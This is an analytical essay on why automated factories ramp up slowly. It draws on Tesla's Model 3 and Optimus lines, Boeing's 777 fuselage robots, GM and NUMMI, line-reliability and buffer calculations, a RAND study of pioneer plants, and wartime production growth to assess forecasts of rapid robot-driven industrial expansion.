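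Tesla's first serious trouble was in Nevada, with an automated line that packed battery cells into modules. Each car used four modules. Tesla had to take over the first two of the line's four zones from its suppliers and redesign them. Musk said the company had rewritten "20 to 30 man years of software in four weeks" for the modules (Fortune, 2017).

Tesla called the module line its main constraint, but the other lines were not ready for 5,000 cars a week either. In short bursts, the paint shop, stamping presses, and seat and drive unit lines had run fast enough for a little over 1,000 cars a week, while body welding, battery pack assembly and final assembly had reached about 500. Even with a perfect module line, Tesla had so far shown it could build only a tenth of its target, and only for short periods.

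In February 2018, Tesla was still working on the modules. It eventually cleared this bottleneck by improving the original lines and adding several semi-automated ones, but then general assembly started to hold production back. The main assembly line, GA3, depended on hundreds of robotic lifters to bring parts to the cars. The lifters broke down too often, and Tesla had packed the equipment so densely that speeding up the line was much harder than it had expected.

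In April 2018, Musk admitted that excessive automation was a mistake. Tesla had already scrapped its network of parts conveyors by then. In a letter that May, the company blamed "too much automation too quickly" and said it had replaced robots with semi-automated or manual work on portions of the battery module line, in part of the system that moved materials, and in two of the almost 50 steps of general assembly. Tesla called the automation of the general assembly line otherwise very successful. It described the switch to semi-automated and manual work as temporary and said it intended to return to full automation.

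People often blame such failures on robots' inability to handle flexible parts, such as wiring and carpet, which change shape when gripped. This may have been true of the two assembly steps, but Tesla did not name them. The clearest example is a robot nicknamed Fluffer Bot, which placed fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. Jalopnik's *Tesla Q1 2018 Report* (2018) cites it to illustrate what Musk meant by "We automated some pretty silly things." Korosec reported that Musk also blamed the delays on putting too much new technology into the car at once, so automation was not the only cause.

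Tesla's solution for general assembly was a second line, GA4, laid out much like its older Model S and Model X lines. Tesla said in its August 2018 letter that GA3 and GA4 had roughly equal quality and cost per car. If so, the extra robots on GA3 had not made the cars noticeably cheaper or better. Trying to automate this stage had helped delay Tesla's most important product. The possible saving was small, since general assembly accounted for only about 3 percent of the cost of a Model 3, not counting the components.

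Labour hours per car fell quickly once output rose. In October 2018, Tesla reported that hours per Model 3 had dropped by more than 30 percent in a single quarter and were below those of the Model S and X for the first time. For about a year, then, the company's most automated car had needed more human work than its older ones, probably because the plant employed thousands of people while making few cars. A factory can therefore have many robots and still use a lot of labour per product until it is running properly.

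The 5,000 cars a week Tesla reached at the end of June was also a peak. Over the next three months it averaged about 4,300 a week, not counting planned shutdowns. Stamping, body welding, painting, powertrain assembly and battery pack assembly were all still highly automated, and Tesla's German automation team had designed and built a new automated module line to cut costs. Tesla (2019) said in its next annual update that it had overcome the problems with both the module line and general assembly by the middle of 2018.

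### Boeing's fuselage robots

Boeing spent longer testing its system than Tesla could. At Boeing's 777 factory in Everett, Washington, mechanics used to join the fuselage panels with hand-held tools. Joining the panels of each plane takes about 50,000 fasteners according to Boeing, or 60,000 according to the Los Angeles Times. In 2013 Boeing began planning to have robots drill the holes and install the fasteners, aiming to improve safety and quality.

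The project also changed how the panels fitted together. Workers had previously built each section in a frame bolted to the floor, then lifted it by crane into a huge machine that turned it upright. The new method kept the panels upright from the start and used features such as matching pilot holes to line them up without the frame. Robots from Kuka Systems, a company with long experience of car factories, then worked in tandem on the outside and inside of each panel.

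Before using robotic assembly on aircraft for sale, Boeing assembled a rear fuselage section more than a dozen times. It also put one section through 120,000 simulated flights, three times the design life, and found no problems with how the parts aligned. The simulated flights were good evidence that the fuselage would be strong, but the trial assemblies were too few to show much about whether robots could keep placing tens of thousands of fasteners in plane after plane.

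Boeing had the robots in full production by the end of 2015. When they fell out of sync, work backed up, and by 2016 the company was relying on a lot of overtime to catch up. "It took years off my life," Jason Clark, a Boeing vice president, told the Los Angeles Times. Neither the newspaper nor Boeing gives figures for the rework or any lost output, so this case is weaker evidence than Tesla's about how much failed automation slows production.

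In mid-2019 Boeing began replacing the robots in the forward and aft sections with the track-mounted drills it already used on its 787, and mechanics went back to attaching the fasteners. Machines still drilled through the metal, which had been one of the most physically demanding parts of the job.

A Boeing spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the new system was more reliable and needed "less work by hand and less rework" than the robots. Mechanics now attach the fasteners themselves, so if that is true, fixing the robots' mistakes must have taken more human effort than attaching the fasteners by hand. Boeing also planned no change in the size of the 777 workforce, which suggests that the robots had not saved many jobs.

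Most of the detail comes from a web page on which Boeing defends the quality of the 777, so the company had an interest in presenting the change as an improvement. Boeing had also replaced some of the rivets with fasteners that are easier to install, so some of the gain may have come from this redesign, which would have helped the robots too.

Boeing disputes that the change ended its automation project. It kept using robots for the middle section of the fuselage and kept the self-aligning panels. Robots also make some wing components for the 777X, a newer version of the plane, and help assemble its wings. Boeing doesn't explain why robots succeeded in the middle section but not at either end. The shape may be the reason, since the middle is close to a cylinder while the fuselage narrows towards the nose and tail.

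### How far each company retreated

The table compares the three cases. The evidence on GM is better for what failed than for which jobs people took back.

| | GM | Tesla Model 3 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4,000 robots at Saginaw, and 14,000 across the company by 1990 | 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017 | Robots drilling and installing about 50,000 fasteners per plane, from 2015 |
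| What the company installed | Over 50 robots at Saginaw; 260 robots and 50 guided vehicles at Hamtramck | Automated battery module line, parts conveyors, hundreds of robotic lifters | Robots working in tandem inside and outside the fuselage panels |
| What went wrong | Painting and welding robots, guided vehicles, software | Battery module line, then parts delivery and general assembly | Robots fell out of step and left jobs unfinished |
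| Output | Hamtramck at half capacity after a year | 5,000 a week about six months late | Overtime and rework, but no published figures |
| Return to people or older methods | Conventional moving line for the GM10 cars | Portions of the module line, part of materials handling, two assembly steps | Attaching fasteners in the forward and aft sections |
| What stayed automated | Body welding | Stamping, welding, painting, powertrain, battery packs | Drilling, the middle fuselage section, 777X wing work |

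None of these companies abandoned automation. Machines mostly kept the jobs where a tool repeats a programmed motion on a rigid part held in a known position, such as welding, stamping and drilling. People took back some of the work of bringing parts together and fitting them. Likewise, at Saginaw in 1988, the machines could cut metal, but GM was still struggling to get the assembly area started. This matters for the forecasts because an economy without human labour needs machines to do both kinds of work.

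The line between work that robots can do and work that needs people can move, though. Painting was one of Hamtramck's most notorious failures in the 1980s, but Tesla kept it highly automated in 2018. A forecaster in 1985 would have been wrong to expect either that the robots of the time would paint reliably straight away or that people would always have to do it. The cases therefore give more reason to forecast a later date for full automation than to assume that particular jobs will always need people.

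The three cases also show how long a company may keep using a system that isn't working. Tesla changed course about nine months after production started. Boeing took three and a half years to begin replacing its fuselage robots, and GM kept Saginaw Vanguard open for almost six years without reaching the lights-out goal. Tesla may have been quicker partly because its problem was more visible: hundreds of thousands of customers were waiting, and it had a public target to meet every quarter.

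## Why can a few unreliable stations hold back a whole automated line?

Each product on an assembly line has to visit every station in order. If no extra parts are waiting between stations, one stopped station stops the whole line, because the stations before it have nowhere to put their work and the stations after it have nothing to work on. That is how one broken welding machine could idle GM's Hamtramck line, and how faulty robotic lifters could delay Tesla's Model 3 production.

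### Fifty stations in a row

Suppose a line has 50 stations, each works 99 percent of the time, and the line runs only when all 50 are working. If the stations break down independently, even while the line is stopped, the line runs 0.99 to the power 50, or about 60 percent, of the time.

Many machines fail only while they are working, which makes the result a little better. Gershwin (2016), in *Single-part-type, multiple stage systems*, a set of MIT lecture slides, gives Buzacott's formula for this case. The line's output, as a share of what it would make if nothing ever failed, is

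1 / (1 + *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₅₀)

Here *d* is a station's average repair time divided by its average running time between failures. A station that works 99 percent of the time has a *d* of 1/99. Fifty of these add up to 0.505, so the line produces 1/1.505, or about 66 percent, of its full output. (An earlier set of slides, Gershwin (2010), *Manufacturing Systems Analysis Lectures 6-9*, has both formulas but prints the inequality between them the wrong way round. The 60 percent method always gives the lower figure.)

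If each station works 99.9 percent of the time, both methods give about 95 percent for the whole line. The same equipment then makes over 40 percent more than at 99 percent, although someone watching a single station would hardly notice the difference. In the growth forecasts, this gain would count as higher utilisation.

A few unreliable stations can account for most of a line's lost output. Suppose 45 of the stations work 99.9 percent of the time and the other five work 95 percent. By Buzacott's formula, the line delivers 76 percent of its full output. Making the 45 good stations perfect would raise this only to 79 percent, while improving the other five to 99.9 percent would raise it to 95 percent.

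Real equipment has been much less reliable than this. *From Fixed to Flexible* (MacDuffie and Pil, 1996), a survey of car plants around the world, describes plants working overtime, and sometimes a third shift, because some automated equipment had failure rates as high as 30 percent. If that means the equipment was down 30 percent of the time, an unbuffered line containing it could have run at most 70 percent of the time, however reliable its other machines were.

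### What buffers change, and what they cost

A buffer is a space between two stations where parts can wait. When the first station stops, the second can work through the waiting parts, and when the second stops, the first can keep going until the space is full. Four buffers would divide the line of 50 stations at 99 percent into five groups of ten, each running about 91 percent of the time. If the buffers were large enough, the whole line could approach 91 percent, compared with 66 percent without them.

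Smaller buffers recover less of the lost output. In one of Gershwin's examples, two identical machines each run for 100 cycles on average before failing and take ten cycles to repair. Either machine alone would work 91 percent of the time, but with no buffer between them, the pair produces only 83 percent of its maximum output. Solving the equations gives 86 percent with a buffer that holds ten parts and about 90 percent with one that holds 100. The ten-part buffer therefore recovers less than a third of the output lost by having no buffer, and even the 100-part buffer doesn't recover all of it.

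A buffer with 100 places between two identical machines would hold 50 parts on average. In a car body shop, the materials and work in one part can cost up to $10,000, according to *Performance evaluation of a production line operated under an echelon buffer policy* (2019). At that price, the 50 parts would tie up $500,000, not counting the floor space and the equipment to move them. An economy trying to double every year would have to keep duplicating this stock too.

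Buffers can also hide faults. If a station starts making bad parts, the buffer may fill with them before the next station uses one and anybody finds out. According to *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing* (MacDuffie and Krafcik, 1992), Toyota therefore kept buffers small so that problems would show up quickly and workers would have to solve them. MacDuffie and Krafcik call this approach "fragile" because a single late delivery can shut the plant. It works only if people are good at finding and removing the causes of stoppages.

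Companies can also buy a second machine to stand beside an unreliable one, or replace the single long line with separate cells that each build whole products. With 50 cells, a breakdown in one would cut output by only a fiftieth. But every cell would need its own tools, and specialised tools would be idle much of the time. General-purpose robots could make this layout cheaper, so the robot-heavy plants that Binder imagines might lose less to breakdowns than GM's and Tesla's lines of specialised machines did.

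Deciding where to put buffers and which machine to improve is mostly calculation. In the late 1980s GM began developing algorithms to find bottlenecks and place buffers, and systems to collect the data for them from the factory floor. This work gained GM over $2.1 billion in savings and extra revenue across more than 30 plants, according to *General Motors Increases Its Production Throughput*. The forecasters can reasonably expect AI to be good at this kind of analysis, which doesn't depend on better robots.

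### What people do when something goes wrong

According to Gershwin's 2010 slides, the line formulas assume that someone is always free to repair a failed station and that every part comes out good. In most factories, people keep both assumptions roughly true.

Repair time matters as much as the number of failures. Suppose each of the 50 stations jams once in every 100 minutes of running. If somebody nearby clears each jam in one minute, an unbuffered line delivers 67 percent of its full output. If clearing a jam takes ten minutes, it delivers 17 percent. If workers notice enough bad parts to prevent half the jams, and clear the rest in one minute each, it delivers 80 percent. Removing workers who seem to do very little most of the time can therefore greatly reduce a factory's output.

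Much of this work relies on sight and touch. A worker pushing a plug into a socket can feel it catch, pull back and try again at a slightly different angle. A robot that only repeats a programmed motion will either push harder or stop. IMD's *Tesla's problem*, a commentary from around 2018 on the Model 3 delays, argues that in a highly automated plant, small errors from worn floors and imprecisely placed parts build up until a component is not where the next machine needs it. People correct many of these errors without thinking, so the errors are never recorded as failures.

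Undetected mistakes add up too. If each of 50 stations made such a mistake on one product in a thousand, about 5 percent of products would leave the line with a fault. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) describes how Toyota dealt with this. Toyota expected every worker to look for defects, pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line. It also trained each worker to do six to eight jobs, so people could move where they were needed.

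People also make machines more reliable over time. MacDuffie and Krafcik report that Japanese plants often had workers install and debug new equipment, so the people who would run it learned its peculiarities. In many plants, outside contractors did this work and took the knowledge with them when they left. Changing the die in a stamping press once took several hours, but workers and engineers at most Japanese plants had cut this to under ten minutes, often without buying much new equipment.

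### Why fixed automation is slow to follow new products

Fixed automation is machinery built for a particular job, such as a welding machine designed around one car body. When the product changes, engineers may have to redesign the fixtures that hold the parts, rewrite the machines' programs for the new positions, and test that nothing collides and every joint holds. A worker may need only new instructions, some practice and perhaps a different tool.

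In the early 1980s, Volkswagen set out to automate 25 percent of Golf and Jetta assembly in Hall 54, but the hall missed its productivity and cost targets and needed major changes within a few years. Jürgens, in *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*, writes that most cars passed through long rows of transfer machines, which carry out a fixed sequence of operations. Robots made up only about 2.5 percent of the automation equipment. The transfer machines often broke down, but Jürgens thinks a more basic weakness was that they could not cope with the growing number of models and options.

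VW abandoned the design in 1997 and built parallel lines that used far more robots and could each make every version of the car. The automated share of assembly work rose only slightly, to about 33 percent, and VW did not need fewer workers. In 2012 the share was still around 30 percent. More flexible machines thus helped VW make a greater variety of cars without taking over much more of the work.

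Flexible machines have done better in welding. An operator can often teach a robot a new weld by moving its tip to the right spot, whereas changing a fixed machine takes engineers and a lot of money. MacDuffie and Pil describe a Nissan system in which robots both held and welded the body parts, so the system could switch immediately between almost any of Nissan's models.

A robot factory could avoid much of the trouble at Hall 54 by making a single standard robot. But the forecasters expect robot designs to improve quickly, and each new design could require new fixtures, programs and tests. Shorter product lives already leave manufacturers less time to get good at running a factory before they have to rebuild it, according to the chapter on buffers in Petropoulos, Akkermans and colleagues (2025), *Operations & Supply Chain Management*. A robot maker would have to choose between improving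 its product and getting the most out of its existing lines.

### Was GM's management the real problem?

Many observers of the car industry think GM's machines were a secondary problem. "The Toyota joint venture taught that GM management was the problem," said Maryann Keller, a former car industry analyst, in a newspaper column quoted by Lean Blog.

The joint venture was New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI. In 1984 GM and Toyota agreed to reopen a plant in Fremont, California, that GM had closed two years earlier. It had been one of GM's least productive plants, and unexcused absence often exceeded 20 percent. Toyota ran the new plant, but 99 percent of the assembly workers had worked for GM at Fremont. Helper and Henderson report that NUMMI's productivity and quality became comparable to those of Toyota's plants in Japan.

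NUMMI did this without anything like Hamtramck's machinery. The Christian Science Monitor called it GM's most productive American plant in 1986, while the University of Texas' *Failure Reasons*, another page of the student project on GM, says only that it was as productive as GM's high-tech plants. Even if NUMMI only matched them, GM had spent heavily on robots to get a result that Toyota got mostly by organising people differently.

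NUMMI is a better comparison than most because it kept nearly the same workforce. But the workers had just lived through a two-year closure, which may have made them more eager to keep the new plant open. They were also building cars designed by Toyota, which may have been easier to assemble. We also can't tell from NUMMI whether Toyota's managers could have made Hamtramck's robots work.

GM found NUMMI's methods hard to copy. Helper and Henderson repeat a story from Jeffrey Liker, a professor and GM consultant, about a manager ordered to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make another GM plant look the same. The manager knew at once that this was hopeless, because a camera could not record workers' motivation or their relations with managers. GM took more than two decades to use Toyota's practices consistently.

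But giving workers more responsibility does not always make a plant efficient. At its Uddevalla plant in Sweden, Volvo replaced the assembly line with fixed workstations where people did much longer sequences of tasks. NUMMI kept the moving line and specified each job in detail. One comparison put Uddevalla at 40 hours of work per car and NUMMI at 21, though the figures are part of a dispute in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint*.

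### What 62 car plants show

After studying NUMMI, John Krafcik worked with John Paul MacDuffie on a survey of car plants around the world, which began in 1986. Their 1992 chapter covers 62 plants that made non-luxury cars. They measured automation as the share of direct production steps in welding, painting and assembly that machines did. They measured labour as hours worked per car, including those of maintenance and office staff, and adjusted it for differences in the cars and in how much of the work each plant did itself.

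Each plant also received a score for how "lean" it was. Lean plants kept small buffers, organized workers into teams, trained them broadly and had them help solve production problems, while mass production plants had large buffers and narrow jobs. Splitting the sample at its average for automation and again at its average for leanness gives four groups.

| Type of plant | Hours per car | Defects per 100 cars |
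|---|---|---|
| Lean, more automated | 22 | 49 |
| Mass production, more automated | 30 | 79 |
| Lean, less automated | 35 | 73 |
| Mass production, less automated | 41 | 104 |

MacDuffie and Krafcik conclude that lean production is necessary for using high levels of automation effectively, but in their averages the two look more like separate advantages. More automation went with 11 fewer hours per car in mass production plants and 13 fewer in lean ones, and with about 25 fewer defects per 100 cars in both. Very few plants were lean with little automation, so the difference between 11 and 13 hours may mean nothing. MacDuffie and Krafcik also point out that automation and hours were more closely correlated in lean plants (-0.79) than in mass production plants (-0.56), but a closer correlation shows a more consistent relationship, not necessarily more work saved per machine.

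The results come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether automation or lean methods caused the better performance. Well-managed companies may have been better at choosing machines, designing cars and training people. The six best plants were all Japanese-run. MacDuffie and Krafcik did check for other influences, such as plant size and the age of the car's design, and these did not change the basic results. The link between automation and hours is also partly built into the measures, because automating a step removes the labour that went into it.

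Two other limits matter more for the forecasts. Hours per car leave out the cost of the equipment, which a fully automated economy would need to keep down. And hardly any of the automation was in assembly. In 43 plants that MacDuffie and Pil surveyed twice, machines did 63 percent of welding in 1989 but 1 percent of assembly, weighted by the labour involved. (VW's figure of 33 percent uses a different measure.) The comparison therefore shows that automated welding and painting were associated with lower labour hours, but it provides very little evidence about what happens when a company automates the jobs that GM and Tesla tried and failed to automate.

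The second survey, in 1993 and 1994, provides better evidence that robots and work organisation complement each other. MacDuffie and Pil found that plants using both robots and flexible teams improved by more than the sum of the separate gains from each. By then, automation was also associated with fewer defects, even after allowing for work practices and the complexity of the cars. Their analysis of the first survey had found no such link. They suspect companies had learned which machines to remove and how to run the rest. If so, some of the early trouble came from inexperience and went away within about five years.

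Gaps in organisation can close too, though slowly. Among the six largest carmakers in North America, the gap between the most and least productive fell from 10.5 hours per car in 2003 to 3.5 in 2007, according to a press release reproduced in Autoblog's *Chrysler ties Toyota for most efficient manufacturer* (2008). The release credits leaner processes and buyouts through which tens of thousands of workers left. By 2007, more than 20 years had passed since GM and Toyota set up NUMMI.

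### Which causes would better robots remove?

Toyota's attempt at assembly automation is strong evidence that management was not the whole problem. If good management had been enough to make assembly robots worthwhile, Toyota should have succeeded. It was short of workers in the late 1980s, so it automated assembly heavily at its Tahara plant, while designing another plant, in Kyushu, around better working conditions. Jürgens reports that Toyota considered Kyushu a success but judged the automation at Tahara a failure and dismantled it. MacDuffie and Pil found that company after company had reached the same conclusion about large increases in assembly automation, because the equipment was expensive and often needed so much maintenance that it cancelled out the labour it saved.

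So the low level of automation in assembly seems to have mainly technical causes. Robots that could detect a misplaced part, sense when it catches and try again would prevent many stoppages and clear others quickly. They would also need fewer special fixtures, which would make product changes cheaper.

GM's troubles at Hamtramck were much worse than this technical limit made inevitable, largely because of poor organisation, and GM could have avoided much of them with the technology of 1985. A Toyota adviser, Susumu Uchikawa, had warned GM that it was overloading the plant with untested automation and a new workforce, according to Lean Blog. IndustryWeek's *It Came From Japan!* (2005) reports that by 1991 Hamtramck's productivity was 65 percent above its poor 1986 level. Larry Tibbitts, the plant manager, gave most of the credit to involving employees, but also said there had been so much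 unproved technology that "just removing it improved production and efficiency".

Other causes combine technical limits with people's decisions. Rigid machines made Hall 54 slow to change, but VW also chose to keep adding models. MacDuffie and Pil saw plants where robots stood idle for much of each cycle because engineers had packed too many into too small a space. Using fewer robots would reduce this interference, and better robots might too.

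Better robots alone would not replace the people who work out why a line keeps stopping. In a factory without workers, AI would have to do that job too, and it requires diagnosis and planning more than manual skill. Software that learned to do it in one plant could be copied to the next, whereas GM could not copy NUMMI's workforce. But the first plants to use such robots and software would, like Hamtramck in 1985, be full of equipment that nobody had yet run at full production.

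## How long do new factories take to reach their planned output?

Plants like Hamtramck became famous because they went badly, so they are a poor guide to how a typical new plant performs. A better sample comes from *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Department of Energy. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) collected confidential records on 44 plants built in North America over the previous 15 years. Most used some technology that nobody had used commercially before, though a few were standard designs.

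Unlike assembly lines, the plants processed a continuous flow of chemicals, oil or minerals, and their machines did not have to fit parts together. But as on an assembly line without buffers, the failure of one piece of equipment could shut down part or all of a plant.

### Half the plants missed their goal

Companies usually plan for a process plant to produce 85 to 95 percent of its design capacity, with the rest lost to maintenance. Merrow and colleagues had monthly output data for 43 of the plants. They excluded the first six months, when some trouble is normal, and averaged output over the next six. Of the 43 plants, 22 fell short of 85 percent. Output averaged 72 percent of design capacity, and nearly a quarter of the plants produced half their design capacity or less.

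Output in the first three months averaged only about 40 percent. Companies had planned for start-up to take three and a half months on average, but it took seven, after about two years of construction. (The study also puts average output at 63 percent in months seven to nine, with only marginal improvement after that. This is inconsistent with an average of 72 percent for months seven to twelve, which is the figure that agrees with the study's other tables.)

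These figures allow a rough estimate of the production lost to a slow start. If output in months four to six was halfway between 40 and 72 percent, the average plant would have made about 60 percent of its design output in its first year. Compared with a plant that ran at 85 percent from the first day, it would have lost about three and a half months of production. In a growth model, that is like lengthening the construction lag by the same amount.

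Many plants producing less than half their design capacity never recovered, and their owners permanently lowered their expectations. Merrow and colleagues argue that a plant still working badly after a year usually needs a lot of new investment to fix. A plant stuck at 50 percent of its design capacity needs nearly twice as much capital per unit of output as one that reaches that capacity, so a growth model should represent it as lower utilisation rather than only as a delay.

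Even a temporary shortfall in output can be expensive. In the RAND study's example, a hypothetical $1.6 billion shale oil plant has to earn its investors 15 percent a year. If it ran at 85 percent of capacity for 20 years, it could sell oil for just under $40 a barrel. If it ran at 30 percent for the first three years and 90 percent for the other 17, it would have to charge more than $50. An early shortfall would matter even more in an economy that doubled every year, because the missing output would otherwise have gone into building more factories.

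### The cost of each unproven step

The nine plants in which every step was already in commercial use averaged 94 percent of design capacity, while those with one or more unproven steps averaged 66 percent. A step in this study is a stage of the process that changes the material chemically or physically, and it may contain several large machines.

Merrow and colleagues fitted an equation to the results. With rounded coefficients, it is

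*P* = 85.8 − 9.7*N* + 0.33*B* − 4.1*W* − 17.9*S*

Here *P* is average output in months seven to twelve, as a percentage of design capacity, and *N* is the number of unproven steps. *B* is the percentage of the heat and material balance equations that are based on data from earlier plants instead of theory. These equations describe how much heat and material enters and leaves each step, and engineers need them to size the equipment. *W* is a rating from 0 to 5 of how difficult the waste handling was to develop. *S* is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 if it processes liquids or gases.

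Suppose a plant processes liquids, has an average waste rating of 2, and has earlier data for 70 percent of its equations. With one unproven step, its expected output is 85.8 − 9.7 + 23.1 − 8.2, or 91 percent of design capacity, which meets its goal. With five unproven steps, its expected output is 85.8 − 48.5 + 23.1 − 8.2, or 52 percent, and it probably loses money.

Missing data lowers expected output further. If the second plant had earlier data for only 30 percent of its equations, its expected output would fall from 52 to 39 percent. Merrow and colleagues suspect that the share of equations with earlier data partly reflects where the new steps are. An unproven step at the beginning of a process makes every later flow uncertain, while one at the end doesn't affect the calculations for earlier steps.

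The number of unproven steps in a plant predicted its performance better than the percentage of steps that were unproven. We would expect this in a line without buffers, where a failure at any step stops the whole line. Three doubtful steps reduce output about as much in a plant of 30 steps as in a plant of ten, provided the other steps are reliable.

Larger plants performed no worse than smaller ones. After allowing for the four factors in the equation, plants with more steps in total did no worse, and neither did plants that connected proven steps in new ways. Performance also showed no trend over the years the study covers, so the industry does not seem to have been getting better at starting up new plants.

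### Copies and new designs

These results are more encouraging for the growth forecasts than the headline finding about missed goals. An industrial explosion would consist largely of copying factories. The first fully automated robot factory would have many unproven steps, but the hundredth copy might have none, and the conventional plants in RAND's data came close to their full design output within a year. Larger plants also did no worse than smaller ones, which helps the forecasts because they require some very large plants.

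The faster forecasts also assume rapid improvement in robots and production methods, and each change could introduce unproven steps. A robot economy could reduce this risk by testing a new method in a few plants before copying it everywhere. But by the end of a year-long test, an economy that doubled every year would have built half its factories since the test began.

The 15 solids plants averaged 49 percent of design capacity, against 84 percent for the rest. AI might reduce this shortfall by predicting how a new plant will behave. In RAND's equation for plant output, raising the share of design calculations based on earlier data from 26 percent, the average for solids plants, to 100 percent would add 24 percentage points to expected output. But engineers at the plants that did badly had calculated the flows from theory, and the theory was often wrong. AI would need better models of the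 process itself, which would probably be easier to get for a liquid in a pipe than for crushed rock.

It would be a mistake to apply this equation to a robot factory. An assembly line has no obvious equivalent of the heat and material balances, and "solids" in this study means materials like ore rather than parts like gearboxes. The equation accounts for 90 percent of the variation among the 43 plants, but it would probably do worse on new ones because the researchers used those same plants to choose its four variables from more than 20 candidates. They advise companies to re-estimate the numbers from their own experience.

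The general pattern probably does carry over, because the car plants fit it. Hamtramck, full of untested machines, was at half capacity a year after opening, which would have put it among the worst quarter of RAND's plants. Tesla took about a year to reach a Model 3 production rate it had planned to reach in six months, and RAND's plants also took twice as long as planned to start up. Two car plants can't confirm a ratio, and both are well known partly because of their troubles.

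### How fast can a factory go up?

Some companies have built factories much faster than the two years RAND's plants took. The usual example is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which made its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking. That was fast even for China, where Denain and Rivière find that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months. They chose the Shanghai plant as a model for robot factories because car assembly is mechanically closer to humanoid assembly than most other manufacturing is. But the eight months end with trial cars, so they cover construction and early commissioning but not the ramp-up.

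In the West, converting an existing plant is usually quicker than building a new one. Denain and Rivière estimate that fully converting an American car assembly plant takes six to ten months. Tesla was recently slightly faster at its plant in Fremont, California. It stopped making the Model S and Model X there in early May 2026, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla told shareholders that it removed the car lines and then began building a line for Optimus, its humanoid robot. By 21 October, less than six months after making the last cars, the company had started early production on the new line.

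Tesla is also building a second, larger Optimus factory in Texas. Zhou's *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (2026) describes aerial footage showing bare ground at the end of March 2026 and a mostly complete main steel frame by September. Production should begin around summer 2027, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. If Tesla meets that date, the plant will have gone from cleared site to first production in about 15 months, well under the two years Denain and Rivière expect in most Western countries.

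So the construction lags in Binder's model, six months to two years for buildings, look reasonable and may even be cautious for assembly plants. The ramp-up afterward is harder to shorten with more money, because engineers often can't see a fault in a new line until they have fixed the one hiding it.

### What wartime production shows

Wars have forced manufacturers to expand very quickly, and this expansion is the best evidence that output can grow fast even when new factories start up slowly. The table uses the growth rates that Denain and Rivière collected, and its last column converts the faster rate into a doubling time for yearly output.

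| Product | Yearly growth before the shock | Yearly growth after it | Doubling time after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 times | 5 months |
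| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 times | 16 months |

These figures measure actual output, so they already include any trouble the factories had starting up. Output of four of the six products doubled in about a year or less. Wartime manufacturers could open many plants at once and accept that each would run badly at first, as long as total output kept rising.

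The comparison with an industrial explosion is still loose, because American tank factories, like the makers of solar panels and smartphones, could draw on a much larger economy, and the government converted car plants to help them. Wartime growth is better evidence about the early years of a robot build-out, when robot makers would still account for a small part of output and could take factories and materials from other industries.

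Even with massive government funding and wartime urgency, American synthetic rubber needed four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry. Drone production for the war in Ukraine, by contrast, began in small workshops rather than purpose-built factories and passed two million a year, which suggests that simple products can avoid much of the delay.

Denain and Rivière conclude that a demand shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range excludes drones (about 1.2) and rubber (more than 4). They are unsure whether wartime production is a good model for robot production. Demand for a machine that could replace most manual workers might be far larger than demand for tanks, but a peacetime government would have less power to redirect whole industries.

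### How many robots could the world make by 2030?

Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They do not trust this trend, because production started from almost nothing. Four-legged robots are a better guide. Companies made about 81,000 of them in 2025, mainly for inspection and security, and output was doubling every ten months. Output of factory robot arms, a much older product, reached 570,000 but was taking eight years to double.

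In their forecast, robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Applying the wartime speed-up for three years gives 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. But much of 2028 would go into building factories, and suppliers would have to expand too. After allowing for this, they consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

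These lower figures still imply very fast growth. Going from 200,000 to between 1.5 and 3 million in three years means doubling output every nine to twelve months, and reaching 5 to 10 million means doubling it every six to eight months. Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run everything, and they leave out robots building robots. If their estimates are right, robot production can double yearly without any of the things that make the industrial explosion controversial, at least while the numbers are small and the rest of the economy can supply the parts.

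Precision reducers are the humanoid robot part most likely to run short. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for turning force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers of several types. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, the type that carries heavy loads. Denain and Rivière assume that each robot needs six of them, which would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year. The supply of a second type, used in elbows, gives the same limit. Both calculations assume that humanoid makers could buy the entire world supply, although other machines need these gears too.

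Manufacturers could increase the supply of robot reducers fairly quickly. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, while computer chips need nanometres, and they can be made without clean rooms. Existing expansion plans would roughly quadruple output by 2030, and a demand shock might raise it 10- to 30-fold. But dexterous hands could offset much of the gain, because they need so many small joints that a robot might require three times as many reducers as Denain and Rivière assume.

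Binder's industry averages could hide a bottleneck in reducers, the gear units in a robot's joints. A robot can't walk if its hip is missing one. New reducer factories would also have to ramp up before robot factories could reach full output, so the delays would partly add together.

### Tesla's Optimus line

Tesla's Optimus line at Fremont is the best current test of a fast ramp-up in robot production. Tesla designed it to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. According to Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, Musk told investors in October 2026 that the company had installed the "vast majority" of the line and would probably need "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate.

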